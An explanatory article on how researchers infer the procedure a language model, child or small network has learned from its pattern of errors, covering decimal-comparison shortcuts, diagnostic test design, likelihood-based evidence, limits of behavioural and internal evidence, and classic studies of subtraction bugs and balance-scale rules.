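# Inferring the algorithm a model has learned from its pattern of errors

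## What an error pattern is and why it might reveal an algorithm

An error pattern is the record of which problems a system gets wrong and what it answers when it does. Teachers and psychologists have long used such records as clues to how a person is thinking, and researchers now use them to study large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody programs these models to add or compare numbers. Developers train them, chiefly to predict the next piece of a text, by adjusting billions of numerical connections until they do it well. The developers cannot look up whatever procedure for arithmetic a model learns this way, so researchers need some way to infer it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot inspect the connections in many leading models, which leaves behaviour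 as their only evidence.

The function a system computes is the pairing of inputs with answers, and the algorithm is the procedure that gets from the input to the answer. Sorting a list of names, the example in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), is a function. One program might sort by swapping neighbours until no two are out of order, while another might split the list, sort the halves and merge them. The finished lists would be identical, so they wouldn't show which program was used. The distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who called the question of what a system computes the "computational level", a slightly misleading name, and the question of how it does so the "algorithmic level". Ku and colleagues apply Marr's scheme to language models and count systematic errors among the evidence about the algorithm.

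Errors help identify an algorithm because imperfect procedures tend to fail on different problems. To add 48 + 37, a step-by-step algorithm computes each intermediate result and uses it in the next step. It adds 8 and 7 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. A shortcut skips intermediate results and is right only on problems with certain features. For example, a crude shortcut adds each column separately and forgets the carry. It gives 75 for 48 + 37, but it gives the correct 79 for 42 + 37, which has no carry. Someone who tested only sums without carries could not tell the two procedures apart.

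### Comparing 9.9 with 9.11

The number 9.9 is larger than 9.11, since nine tenths is more than eleven hundredths. Language models have got this comparison wrong often enough that Ni's survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as the standard example of one class of failure. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints a transcript in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, compares 9.11 with 9.8. The model writes that the whole-number parts match, that 11 is greater than 8, and that 9.11 is therefore larger.

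That transcript suggests a candidate algorithm, meaning a procedure stated exactly enough to yield predictions, which we can call the whole-number shortcut. When two numbers have equal parts before the decimal point, the shortcut reads the digits after the point as ordinary whole numbers and picks the number with the larger one. The correct method instead compares those digits one place at a time, counting a missing digit as zero, and the first difference decides. For 9.9 and 9.11, the first digits after the point are 9 and 1, so 9.9 is larger.

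We can use algebra to find the pairs the shortcut gets wrong. If we read the digits after the point as whole numbers, we can call them *a* for the shorter decimal and *b* for the longer one, which has *k* more digits. The longer decimal is smaller when *b* < *a* × 10^*k*, but the shortcut picks it as the larger one when *b* > *a*. So the shortcut is wrong exactly when *a* < *b* < *a* × 10^*k*. The pair 9.9 and 9.11 meets this condition because 9 < 11 < 90.

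Suppose three systems take a test of 100 pairs. The first uses the digit-by-digit method without error, and the second uses the whole-number shortcut. The third uses the digit-by-digit method but gets a random fifth of the problems wrong.

| Kind of pair | Example | Pairs in the test | Digit by digit | Whole-number shortcut | Digit by digit with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different whole-number parts | 8.7 and 9.11 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
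| Equally long decimals | 9.25 and 9.31 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Longer decimal is larger | 9.4 and 9.52 | 25 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Longer decimal is smaller, but its digits make the bigger whole number | 9.9 and 9.11 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Longer decimal is smaller, and its digits make the smaller whole number | 9.5 and 9.03 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Whole test | | 100 | 100% | 80% | 80% |

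The shortcut and the careless method have the same average score but almost nothing else in common. The average also depends on which pairs the test includes. If the test had only two pairs like 9.9 and 9.11 instead of twenty, with easier pairs replacing the other eighteen, the shortcut would score 98%.

The left-hand column sorts the problems by structural features, which are countable properties of a problem's form, such as the number of decimals, carries or steps. A system's error profile is its accuracy as a function of one or more of these features, together with its particular wrong answers. Pairs like 9.9 and 9.11 are diagnostic problems because the candidate algorithms would produce different answers or different accuracy on them. The other rows do little to distinguish the algorithms.

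The last row distinguishes the whole-number shortcut from a similar rule. Some children take the longer decimal to be the larger number, a habit that the University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* calls longer-is-larger. Both rules wrongly pick 9.11 over 9.9. On 9.5 and 9.03, the longer-is-larger rule wrongly picks 9.03, whereas the whole-number shortcut compares 5 with 3 and gets the right answer by luck.

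Mathematics educators built such a test well before language models existed. Steinle and Stacey (2004), in *Persistence of Decimal Misconceptions and Readiness to Move to Expertise*, describe thirty pairs of decimals from which they infer a pupil's rule. Two of the pairs are 4.8 with 4.63 and 4.45 with 4.4502. A pupil who thinks that shorter decimals are larger correctly picks 4.8 over 4.63 but wrongly picks 4.45 over 4.4502. A pupil who reads the decimals as whole numbers gets the first pair wrong and the second right, so both pupils score one out of two. Steinle and Stacey report that most errors on the test are systematic. However, the University of Melbourne's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* reports that about a fifth of pupils follow no consistent known rule, a share that hardly changes with age.

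In language models, the famous mistake has received far more attention than the pattern of right and wrong answers on similar problems. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, on five pairs: 9.8 with 9.11, 8.7 with 8.12, 7.85 with 7.9, 3.4 with 3.25, and 10.9 with 10.11. All five satisfy the inequality above, so a model using the whole-number shortcut would miss every one. In a question-and-answer format, Llama missed 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11 but got the other three right. Five pairs is a tiny sample, but the three correct answers are enough to rule out the shortcut as this model's general method of comparing decimals, even though the shortcut explains the famous error.

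### The recipe

Studies of this kind differ a great deal in their tasks and models, but most of them follow the same five steps.

1. Name the candidate algorithms, each precisely enough that a person could carry it out with pencil and paper.
2. Derive each candidate's error profile: where it fails, and which wrong answer it gives there.
3. Build diagnostic problems, and keep them as alike as possible in every respect except the structural feature of interest.
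4. Give the problems to the model, and record its accuracy at each value of the feature along with its wrong answers.
5. Compare the observed profile with the predicted ones.

In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) looked at problems in which some subtractions take away a variable rather than a number. They reasoned that a model working step by step should do about equally well however many of these subtractions a problem contains, while a model relying on a shortcut should do worse as the number of these subtractions grows. They then found that several large language models did worse on problems with more of them.

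A model's wrong answers often narrow down which algorithm it has learned more than its accuracy does. They are more informative for sums, which can go wrong in hundreds of ways, than for questions with two options, which have only one wrong answer. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) examines the mistakes of Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers each. Llama's wrong answers were close to the right ones in their digits rather than in value, as 527 is to 427. A system with a vague sense of quantity would miss by a little, perhaps answering 429. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the units digit. That pattern fits a model that handles the digits of a number more or less separately. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) traces most addition mistakes in much larger models to misaligning one of the numbers or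 mishandling a carry in a borderline column.

### Why the profile can mislead

Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would give, such as 50% for a choice between two numbers. A score near chance usually means the model is guessing, but a consistent wrong rule can also produce one. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Mistral-7B scored 50.00% and Llama-2-7B 50.81%. Both almost always chose the second number, so they were right when the larger number came second. Sorting the answers by position reveals this rule, which the average hides. Chance level is lower when answers are free-form. For example, Lin and colleagues used arithmetic that wraps round at 23, as hours wrap round at 12, so there are 23 possible answers and a guess is right about 4% of the time.

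At the other end is the ceiling, where accuracy is so close to 100% that too few errors remain to form a pattern. The models that Yuchi and colleagues tested made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, which is compatible with any algorithm that solves those problems correctly. This problem is becoming more common as models improve. Ni notes that leading models exceed 95% on GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Researchers respond by making the problems harder. One of the models that Lin and colleagues trained was almost perfect on problems of up to six steps, so they looked for its error profile on seven-step problems.

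They can also have the model answer without a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps written before the answer, like the Qwen transcript above. Solving a multi-step problem inside the network, without writing out the steps, is called implicit reasoning. Many of the studies instruct the model to answer at once, so their findings are about implicit reasoning. The same model may use a quite different procedure when it is free to write out its steps.

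A confound is something that varies along with the structural feature and could itself cause the errors. Longer additions tend to contain more carries, for example, so a fall in accuracy on sums with many carries may be due to length alone. The most persistent confound in arithmetic is the way text is divided into tokens, the chunks a language model receives, which may be a word, part of a word or several digits. Ni attributes the mistake about 9.9 and 9.11 to this division. If a model's tokens can hold several digits, the 11 in 9.11 may arrive as a single unit, with no separate first digit to compare with the 9. The same model might therefore do better on this pair if it received each digit separately. Arithmetic that wraps round at 23 also helps here, because its numbers are small enough to fit in one token each.

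Models also write their answers one token at a time, from left to right, and each token depends on the text so far. People add from right to left because carries move that way. A model that must write a sum immediately has to write the leading digits before any of the columns that might carry into them. Mistakes in the leading digits may therefore reflect the order of writing as much as a faulty method of adding.

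The layout of a question can also affect whether a model gets it wrong. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct compared 9.8 and 9.11 incorrectly every time in Sandoval's question-and-answer format and correctly every time in a plainer one. There were a thousand runs of each, but random sampling was switched off, so they amount to something closer to one observation than a thousand. If the hard pairs had appeared in one format and the easy pairs in the other, the difference in errors would have looked like an effect of the decimals.

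When researchers can inspect a model's internals, they can check an interpretation of its errors against its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between question and answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity from those activations. A probe trained on the activations of Mistral-7B, the model that kept choosing the second number, identified the larger number 96% of the time, so the activations contained the information even though the model's answers did not reflect it. A probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. Activation patching tests whether activations affect the output by replacing some of them with activations from another input. When Sandoval copied part of one layer's activations from the plain format into the question-and-answer format, Llama's answer on 9.8 and 9.11 switched from wrong to right.

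### What knowing the algorithm is good for

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that two models with identical answers on every test so far may compute them in very different ways, one of them by a brittle shortcut. The difference shows up only on problems that nobody has tried. For example, a model that uses the whole-number shortcut would pass a test of thousands of price comparisons, because prices all have two decimals. Asked whether 0.5 or 0.25 milligrams is the larger dose, the same model would pick 0.25, because 25 is larger than 5. Ni lists dose comparison among the tasks on which clinical software built on language models has failed.

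Anyone who knew that the model used the shortcut could have predicted that mistake without running the model. The tutoring system in *A Case Study in Knowledge Discovery and Elicitation* (2013) similarly estimates which misconception a pupil holds and then predicts which types of decimal problem the pupil will get wrong. Ku and colleagues propose applying the same idea to language models, using an understanding of how the models work to design tasks they should fail.

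The remedy also depends on the algorithm. Of the two systems that scored 80% on the imaginary test, the careless one would improve if it answered each question three times and the majority answer were used. If its slips are independent, its accuracy would rise to about 90%. Repetition would not help the system with the shortcut, because it would choose 9.11 every time.

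## What input-output behaviour can establish in principle

The last step of the recipe is to compare the model's error profile with the profiles that the candidate algorithms predict. Statisticians do this with likelihoods. A candidate's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the answers the model actually produced. If those answers are twenty times as probable under one candidate as under another, and the two seemed equally plausible beforehand, the odds are now 20 to 1 in favour of the first.

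An algorithm alone does not supply these probabilities, because it gives one definite answer to each problem. Taken literally, the whole-number shortcut always gets the comparison of 9.9 and 9.11 wrong, so a single right answer would refute it, even if that answer were a fluke. Researchers therefore combine each candidate with an assumption about noise, for example that the model departs from the procedure at random on 3% of problems. Every comparison is then between two such combinations, so a bad noise assumption can lead researchers to reject a good algorithm. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe the same difficulty in research that uses language models to explain human thinking. They call the assumptions that connect a model's outputs to human measurements "linking hypotheses" and warn that a strong fit under one may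 vanish under another.

### How many problems it takes

Suppose a model would get 95% of a test right if it had learned one candidate algorithm and 98% if it had learned another. Each wrong answer multiplies the odds in favour of the first algorithm by 2.5 (5%/2%), and each right answer multiplies them by about 0.97 (95%/98%). A right answer therefore barely changes the odds, and wrong answers, which change them much more, are rare.

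The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average evidence per problem. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for each possible answer, then average these logarithms according to how often each answer occurs if the first candidate is true. When answers are simply right or wrong, and the true candidate predicts accuracy *p* while the rival predicts *q*, the formula is:

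KL = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithmic evidence from independent problems can be summed. Odds of 20:1 correspond to ln 20, about 3.0. Dividing this by the KL divergence per problem gives the number of problems at which the expected total evidence reaches 20:1.

| Accuracy under the true candidate | Accuracy under the rival | KL divergence per problem | Problems needed for 20:1 |
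|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 0.016 | 184 |
| 98% | 95% | 0.012 | 247 |
| 50% | 97% | 1.075 | 2.8 |
| 97% | 50% | 0.558 | 5.4 |

The last two rows describe diagnostic problems, which researchers build because three well-chosen problems can provide as much evidence as 184 ordinary ones. The order of the candidates matters because a single wrong answer is strong evidence against a prediction of 97%, while a single right answer is only weak evidence against a prediction of 50%.

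These numbers are averages, and a single run can give weaker or even misleading evidence. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, three problems push the odds past 20:1 only when the model gets at least two wrong, which happens half the time. One time in eight, it gets all three right, and the odds then favour the wrong candidate by about 7:1. With a few dozen diagnostic problems, such misleading results are very unlikely.

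The specific wrong answer a model gives can be much stronger evidence about its algorithm than the fact that it is wrong. Suppose one model uses the shortcut of forgetting the carry 97% of the time, which gives 75 for 48 + 37. Another model adds properly but makes errors 3% of the time, spread evenly over thirty wrong answers. The answer 75 then has a probability of 97% under the shortcut and 0.1% under proper addition, so seeing it once favours the shortcut by 970 to 1. If every error in proper addition came from forgetting a carry, the ratio would fall to about 32 to 1.

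### Algorithms that no test of the outputs can separate

If two candidates give the same probability to every answer on every problem, the KL divergence between them is zero and no number of problems will distinguish them. The two sorting programs that produce identical lists are an example. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) generalise this into a theory of what a finite experiment can establish about how a system computes.

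Their theory starts from a claim about a mechanism and considers every rival mechanism that would make the claim false. Some rivals are easy to distinguish from the true mechanism, and the hardest one sets the cost of the experiment. The information distance, written D\*, is the KL divergence per trial from this hardest rival when the experimenter divides the trials among the available measurements in the best possible way. In symbols,

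D\* = max over *w* of min over *r* of Σ *w*ₐ KLₐ(true ‖ *r*)

where *r* runs over the rivals, *a* runs over the kinds of trial, and *w*ₐ is the share of trials of kind *a*. He and colleagues then fix α, the largest acceptable probability of asserting the claim when it is false. They prove that if D\* is zero, no valid procedure can assert even a true claim with a probability above α, however long the experiment runs. If D\* is positive, a procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is ln 20, so the figures in the table are the simplest instances of this bound, with one kind of trial and one rival.

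He and colleagues also construct a pair of small networks for which D\* is exactly zero. The first contains loops, because each of its four units takes the other three as input and signals, with some noise, whether an odd number of them are on. The second is a loop-free chain in which each unit makes a noisy copy of the one before. The experimenter sets one unit and reads the output two steps later. The starting values of the other units cancel out in the first network, so both networks only pass on the input, and the output matches it about 58% of the time in each. Recording one unit halfway through distinguishes the networks, with average evidence of 20:1 after about 17 trials. The equivalence holds only for outputs read at that delay, but He and colleagues prove that every network with loops has a loop-free equivalent for any given delay.

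Training can also produce such pairs without anyone designing them. He and colleagues trained thirty small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All thirty reached 100% accuracy on sequences of six binary digits, so they gave the same answers on all 64 possible sequences of that length. The researchers then used activation patching to find the smallest set of a network's six hidden units that controlled the answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that networks with equal accuracy can differ internally, but weaker evidence that they use different algorithms. A network could update the same odd-or-even record after each digit whether it stores that record in two units or in four.

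The thirty networks performed at ceiling, so there were no errors that might have distinguished them. Right answers can still rule out candidate algorithms that would make mistakes. Fourteen right answers in a row favour a perfect method over one with 80% accuracy by more than 20:1. But a million correct sums would not show whether a model adds from right to left or from left to right, going back to fix the carries.

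Two algorithms may also differ only on problems that nobody has tried. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore considered a sealed machine with a finite number of internal states, which an experimenter can study only by feeding in inputs and recording outputs. He proved that for any finite experiment on such a machine, some different machine would have given the same results, and only a further experiment would reveal the difference. A machine tested on a thousand inputs, for example, might contain a counter that changes its behaviour on input 1,001.

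If the experimenter knows the maximum number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other, a finite experiment can identify the machine, though it can't distinguish between machines that behave identically on all inputs. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Automata, experiments with*, notes that no algorithm can decipher every machine of a standard type when the number of states is unknown, although experimenters can still decipher a large part of them. A language model also has a finite number of states, but too many for the bound to help in practice. Researchers therefore favour simple explanations, which rules out the hidden counter but not shortcuts, because a shortcut is often simpler than the correct method.

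### How the comparison can pick the wrong candidate

Even when two algorithms behave differently, a flexible enough noise assumption can hide the difference. In the imaginary test of 100 decimal pairs, the whole-number shortcut missed all twenty pairs like 9.9 and 9.11. A model that compares digit by digit and slips at random on a fifth of all problems would miss all twenty about once in 100 trillion tests. But if the slip rate can differ between kinds of pair, digit-by-digit comparison with a 100% slip rate on these pairs and none elsewhere fits exactly as well as the shortcut.

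Moderate slip rates are plausible, even though a rate of 100% is not. Each carry in an addition is one more operation that can go wrong. If the risk is 10% per carry, a sound method will score 90% on sums with one carry, 81% with two and 73% with three, and someone could easily mistake that decline for evidence of a shortcut. The same question arises for the chained subtractions that Lin and colleagues used. They predicted that a step-by-step model should do equally well however many variables it subtracts, which assumes that subtracting a variable is no more error-prone than subtracting a number. The best protection is to settle the noise assumption before looking at the diagnostic problems, for instance by estimating the slip rate on problems where the candidate algorithms agree.

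Likelihoods also rank only the candidates that researchers have listed, which may not include the true algorithm. Suppose a model uses the whole-number shortcut, but the researchers have considered only digit-by-digit comparison and the longer-is-larger rule, each with a 3% slip rate. The model gets all twenty pairs like 9.9 and 9.11 wrong, as expected under longer-is-larger, but gets all five pairs like 9.5 and 9.03 right, which it should miss under that rule. The results for all 25 pairs are more than 10²² times as likely under longer-is-larger as under digit-by-digit comparison. Yet a model that followed longer-is-larger would get those five pairs right less than once in ten million tests. A large likelihood ratio shows only that one candidate fits much better than another, so researchers also need to check whether the best candidate fits each kind of problem separately.

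A model may also use more than one method, and its average results can then look like those of a method it never used. Suppose a model applies the whole-number shortcut to half of its comparisons and the opposite misconception, that shorter decimals are larger, to the other half. On 9.9 and 9.11, the first rule is wrong and the second is right. On 9.4 and 9.52, the reverse is true. The model scores 50% on both kinds of pair, so it appears to be guessing even though it always follows one of the two rules. Pairs like 9.5 and 9.03 would distinguish it from a model that guesses, because both rules get them right.

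*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a formula for accuracy against length, assuming that a model's method stays the same as problems grow. For adding two equally long numbers, the formula fitted Gemini Flash and DeepSeek but failed completely for Gemini Pro. The suggested explanation is that Gemini Pro switches algorithms between lengths. When the prompt made all three models split the numbers into digits and follow a prescribed procedure, the formula fitted all of them. This supports the explanation without proving it, since the new prompt also made the models write out every intermediate result. The result also doesn't identify the methods Gemini Pro used without that prompt.

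### The dispute over mental imagery

Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1970s, about whether people who imagine a scene store something like a picture or something like a list of statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question. Anderson pointed out that any theory of the mind's internal format makes predictions only together with a theory of the processes that use it, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other.

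The proof divides thinking into three stages. An encoding process turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation *T* turns one representation into another, and a decoding process *D* turns the last one into a response. Suppose a function *f* translates each picture into a description and its inverse, *f*⁻¹, recovers the picture. Under the rival theory, the mind can then translate a description back into a picture, apply *T* and translate the result into a description. To respond, it translates the description back into a picture and applies *D*. The two theories therefore always predict the same responses. They can also predict the same response times, if one assumes that each translated step takes as long as the original.

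Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and judged whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, people rotate a grid of dots a little at a time until the letter is upright. In an equivalent theory based on statements, they hold a description of the letter's lines and angles and change the number for its orientation a little at a time. The second theory doesn't have to include any translation between pictures and statements, so it can be about as simple as the first.

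Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem was sound enough but did not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the five fallacies Hayes-Roth listed was the belief that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. If one format discards a distinction that the other keeps, no such function exists, and the difference can affect performance. Anderson stated the existence of such a function as a condition of the proof, so the disagreement is largely about how often real theories meet that condition.

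Errors can still provide evidence of a shortcut under Anderson's theorem, because the mimic goes through the same sequence of steps as the original, in a different format. A mimic of the shortcut that forgets carries would therefore forget them too, and would still give 75 for 48 + 37. The theorem does rule out using errors to learn the format in which a model stores the digits. Anderson, citing work by Townsend from 1974, also mentions a case more relevant to shortcuts, in which behaviour may not show whether a mind performs operations one after another or all at once.

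Anderson did not conclude that behavioural experiments were pointless. Evidence that refutes one model also refutes every other model that makes the same predictions. For example, Llama got three of Sandoval's five decimal pairs right, which counted against the whole-number shortcut regardless of the internal format Llama might have used to carry it out. Given its noise assumption, a candidate must therefore match the observed error profile, but a match is not enough to establish it. Shah and colleagues reach a similar view of language models as theories of the mind. They say that a match in a single model is at most a "proof of possibility", and they recommend testing several candidates on the contrasts where theories disagree.

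### Looking inside does not settle everything

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that only indirect evidence about the states between input and output could favour one program over others with the same behaviour. For people, such evidence has mostly come from measures like response times. Anderson thought that physiological data could in principle settle whether people represent mental images as pictures or as statements, but noted that neuroscientists had found nothing like direct evidence of either in the brain. Researchers who study an artificial network are much better placed because they can record and change every activation, though they still have to decide what the activations mean.

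In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how far internal evidence narrows the choice of algorithm. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "either but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so the researchers could search it exhaustively. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps.

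They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each inside the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm and the corresponding activations in the network, then checked whether both gave the same output. Both algorithms passed perfectly. Méloux and colleagues add that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, so the right one may be missing from the candidates even when researchers can look inside the network.

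Tiny networks trained on one logical operation are very different from language models. The number of explanations grew with network size, but it fell as Méloux and colleagues trained a network on more operations at once, up to about four. Language models are both much larger and trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a network has different faithful interpretations at different levels of detail, and these need not conflict. The two XOR algorithms, however, were competing explanations at the same level.

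Internal evidence has a problem similar to the noise problem. To say that a network implements an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm. The paper demonstrates this with untrained language models with random connections. The task was to supply the last word of sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", where the right answer is Mary. The untrained models could not do the task, yet with a flexible enough map they matched an algorithm for it 100% of the time. Most studies avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps, which combine activations by weighted sums. With that restriction, a match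 is some evidence that the network implements the algorithm, but the restriction assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and there is evidence that they do not always do so.

Incomplete access can also make different mechanisms indistinguishable. When He and colleagues left one unit of their four-unit network unrecorded, mechanisms with very different degrees of internal integration produced identical recordings. In larger networks with several unrecorded units, directly changing one of those units revealed differences that no amount of passive recording could.

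How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what someone wants to know. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might be good enough if it helps people predict and change what a network does, even if other explanations do so equally well. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers doesn't need to choose between two algorithms that make the same mistakes on every possible problem.

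## Studies of people: mistakes and response times

Psychologists who study arithmetic cannot record or patch activations, so they learned to infer a great deal from mistakes. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his answers were random. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191. Whenever a column came to ten or more, he wrote the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit. So 5 + 8 gave 1, 7 + 2 gave 9, 9 + 8 gave 1, and 2 + 1 gave 3. The sum came from a word problem, and the teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that the boy had trouble with word problems too.

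### Bugs in subtraction

Brown and Burton (1978) called such errors "bugs", a term from computer programming. A bug is a small change to a correct procedure, such as a missing step. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) set a strict standard for claiming that a pupil has a bug. The bug must predict which problems the pupil will miss across a whole test, and every digit of the wrong answers. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) gives the example of pupils who borrow across a zero without changing it to a nine. This bug predicts that they will answer 98 instead of 188 to 305 − 117, but will get 315 − 117 right.

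A more familiar bug is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top, so that 52 − 38 comes out as 26. New Zealand's National Education Monitoring Project (NEMP) set four problems that require borrowing. For pupils in year 4, who are about eight or nine, this bug predicts the most common wrong answer that NEMP's *Subtraction facts* (1997) lists for each problem.

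| Problem | Right answer | Answer with the bug | Pupils who were right | Pupils who gave the bug's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 37 | 15 | 25 | 34% | 26% |
| 536 − 277 | 259 | 341 | 18% | 24% |
| 400 − 126 | 274 | 326 | 9% | 37% |
| 7146 − 5438 | 1708 | 2312 | 21% | 21% |

The wrong answers could easily have been scattered, since the 447 older pupils who took the same test gave 60 different answers to the last problem. However, the totals for each problem do not show that the same pupils used the bug throughout. At least 16% of the younger pupils must have given the bug's answer to 400 − 126 but not to 7146 − 5438.

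Burton wrote a program called Debuggy to diagnose individual pupils. It compared their answers with those produced by a catalogue of bugs, alone and in combination. Researchers ran it on thousands of pupils and found 76 subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn call the catalogue "ad hoc (by design!)", because they described bugs in the most flexible language they could find. Even with that flexibility, a bug is unlikely to match every digit of a test by luck, though it could more easily match a few right and wrong marks.

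Many pupils' errors matched nothing in the catalogue. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, estimate that such programs fail to diagnose about half of pupils. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* presents a simpler model, in which pupils omit rules or bring in rules from other kinds of arithmetic. On more than 1,500 problems done by ten-year-olds, the model accounted for about two-thirds of the errors not caused by misremembered number facts.

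In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) reports a study in which 49% of American third-graders had stable bugs, against 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders. VanLehn attributes the decline to a rise in the share of pupils who knew the correct method, from 19% to 60%. That can't be the whole explanation, because stable bugs also became less common among pupils who were not yet free of bugs, falling from about 60% of them in third grade to about a third in fifth.

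Other pupils had bugs that came and went, sometimes within a single test. VanLehn explains this by noting that American textbooks introduced borrowing with only two-column problems. In those problems, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one. In 365 − 109 these are different columns, and a pupil who has learned only from two-column examples may get stuck. Borrowing from the 6 gives the right answer, 256. Borrowing from the 3 gives 166, and borrowing without reducing any digit gives 266. One pupil did all three on the same test, reducing no digit on three early problems, borrowing correctly on the next two that posed this difficulty, and borrowing from the leftmost column on seven later ones.

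Brown and VanLehn predicted this switching before anyone observed it. They argued that a pupil who gets stuck improvises, and may improvise differently the next time. A single gap in the pupil's knowledge can therefore produce several different wrong answers, and a researcher looking for one rule behind all of them would conclude that the pupil was erratic. The kind of problem the pupil gets stuck on is then a better clue to the gap than the particular wrong answer.

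Even error-free written work may not show which procedure a pupil used. To borrow across several zeros, a pupil might treat each zero as a new borrowing problem inside the previous one, or might move left, adding ten to each zero until reaching a digit to reduce, and then move back. VanLehn points out that both procedures fit what many pupils write. He chose the nested one because of a separate assumption about how much pupils learn from each lesson, so his choice depends on that assumption being right.

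### Rules on a balance scale

Robert Siegler (1976), in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development*, inferred children's rules from their accuracy on selected problems rather than from their exact wrong answers. Children saw a balance scale with weights on pegs and predicted whether it would tip left, tip right or balance. The correct method is to multiply weight by distance from the centre on each side and compare the results, called torques. Siegler proposed three simpler rules that children might use first, and worked out how accurate each would be on six types of problem. In the examples below, "3 at 2" means three weights on the second peg.

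| Problem type | Example | Weight only | Weight, then distance if weights are equal | Both, with a guess if they conflict | Multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same on both sides | 2 at 3, 2 at 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only weight differs | 4 at 2, 2 at 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only distance differs | 2 at 4, 2 at 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 4 at 2, 2 at 3 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 100% |
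| Conflict, farther side falls | 3 at 2, 2 at 4 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Conflict, scale balances | 4 at 2, 2 at 4 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 100% |

Children who look only at weight should get the problems in the fourth row right, while older children who have learned that distance matters should start guessing and do worse. Siegler found this decline with age. The answers of nearly nine in ten of the 120 children, aged 5 to 17, fitted one of the four rules.

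But the rules also predict that a child should be equally accurate on all problems of the same type. A child who ignores distance should miss every problem in which only distance differs, whether the distances differ by one peg or four. Ferretti and Butterfield (1986), in *Are Children's Rule-Assessment Classifications Invariant Across Instances of Problem Types?*, varied the size of the difference in torque. Children tended to look more advanced on problems with large differences, which psychologists call the torque-difference effect.

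James McClelland (1989), in *Parallel Distributed Processing: Implications for Cognition and Development*, offered an account of both the stages and the effect. McClelland trained a small neural network to predict which side would go down, giving it extra practice on problems in which only weight varied. Training gradually strengthened the network's connections without giving it any explicit rules. Its predictions still went through periods that Siegler's method would classify as one rule after another, although it never settled on the correct rule.

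A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a system adds the difference in weight to 0.15 times the difference in distance, and predicts that the scale will balance if the total is within 0.35 of zero. When the weights are equal and their distances from the center differ by two pegs, the total is 0.30, so the system wrongly predicts balance. When the distances differ by three pegs, the total is 0.45, and the prediction is right. If the scale has five pegs a side, the system always picks the heavier side when weight and distance conflict. On a test in which distances never differ by more than two pegs, its answers would therefore perfectly fit a rule that uses only weight. On a test in which distances differ by three or four pegs, its answers would perfectly fit a rule that uses weight and then distance, although the system follows neither rule.

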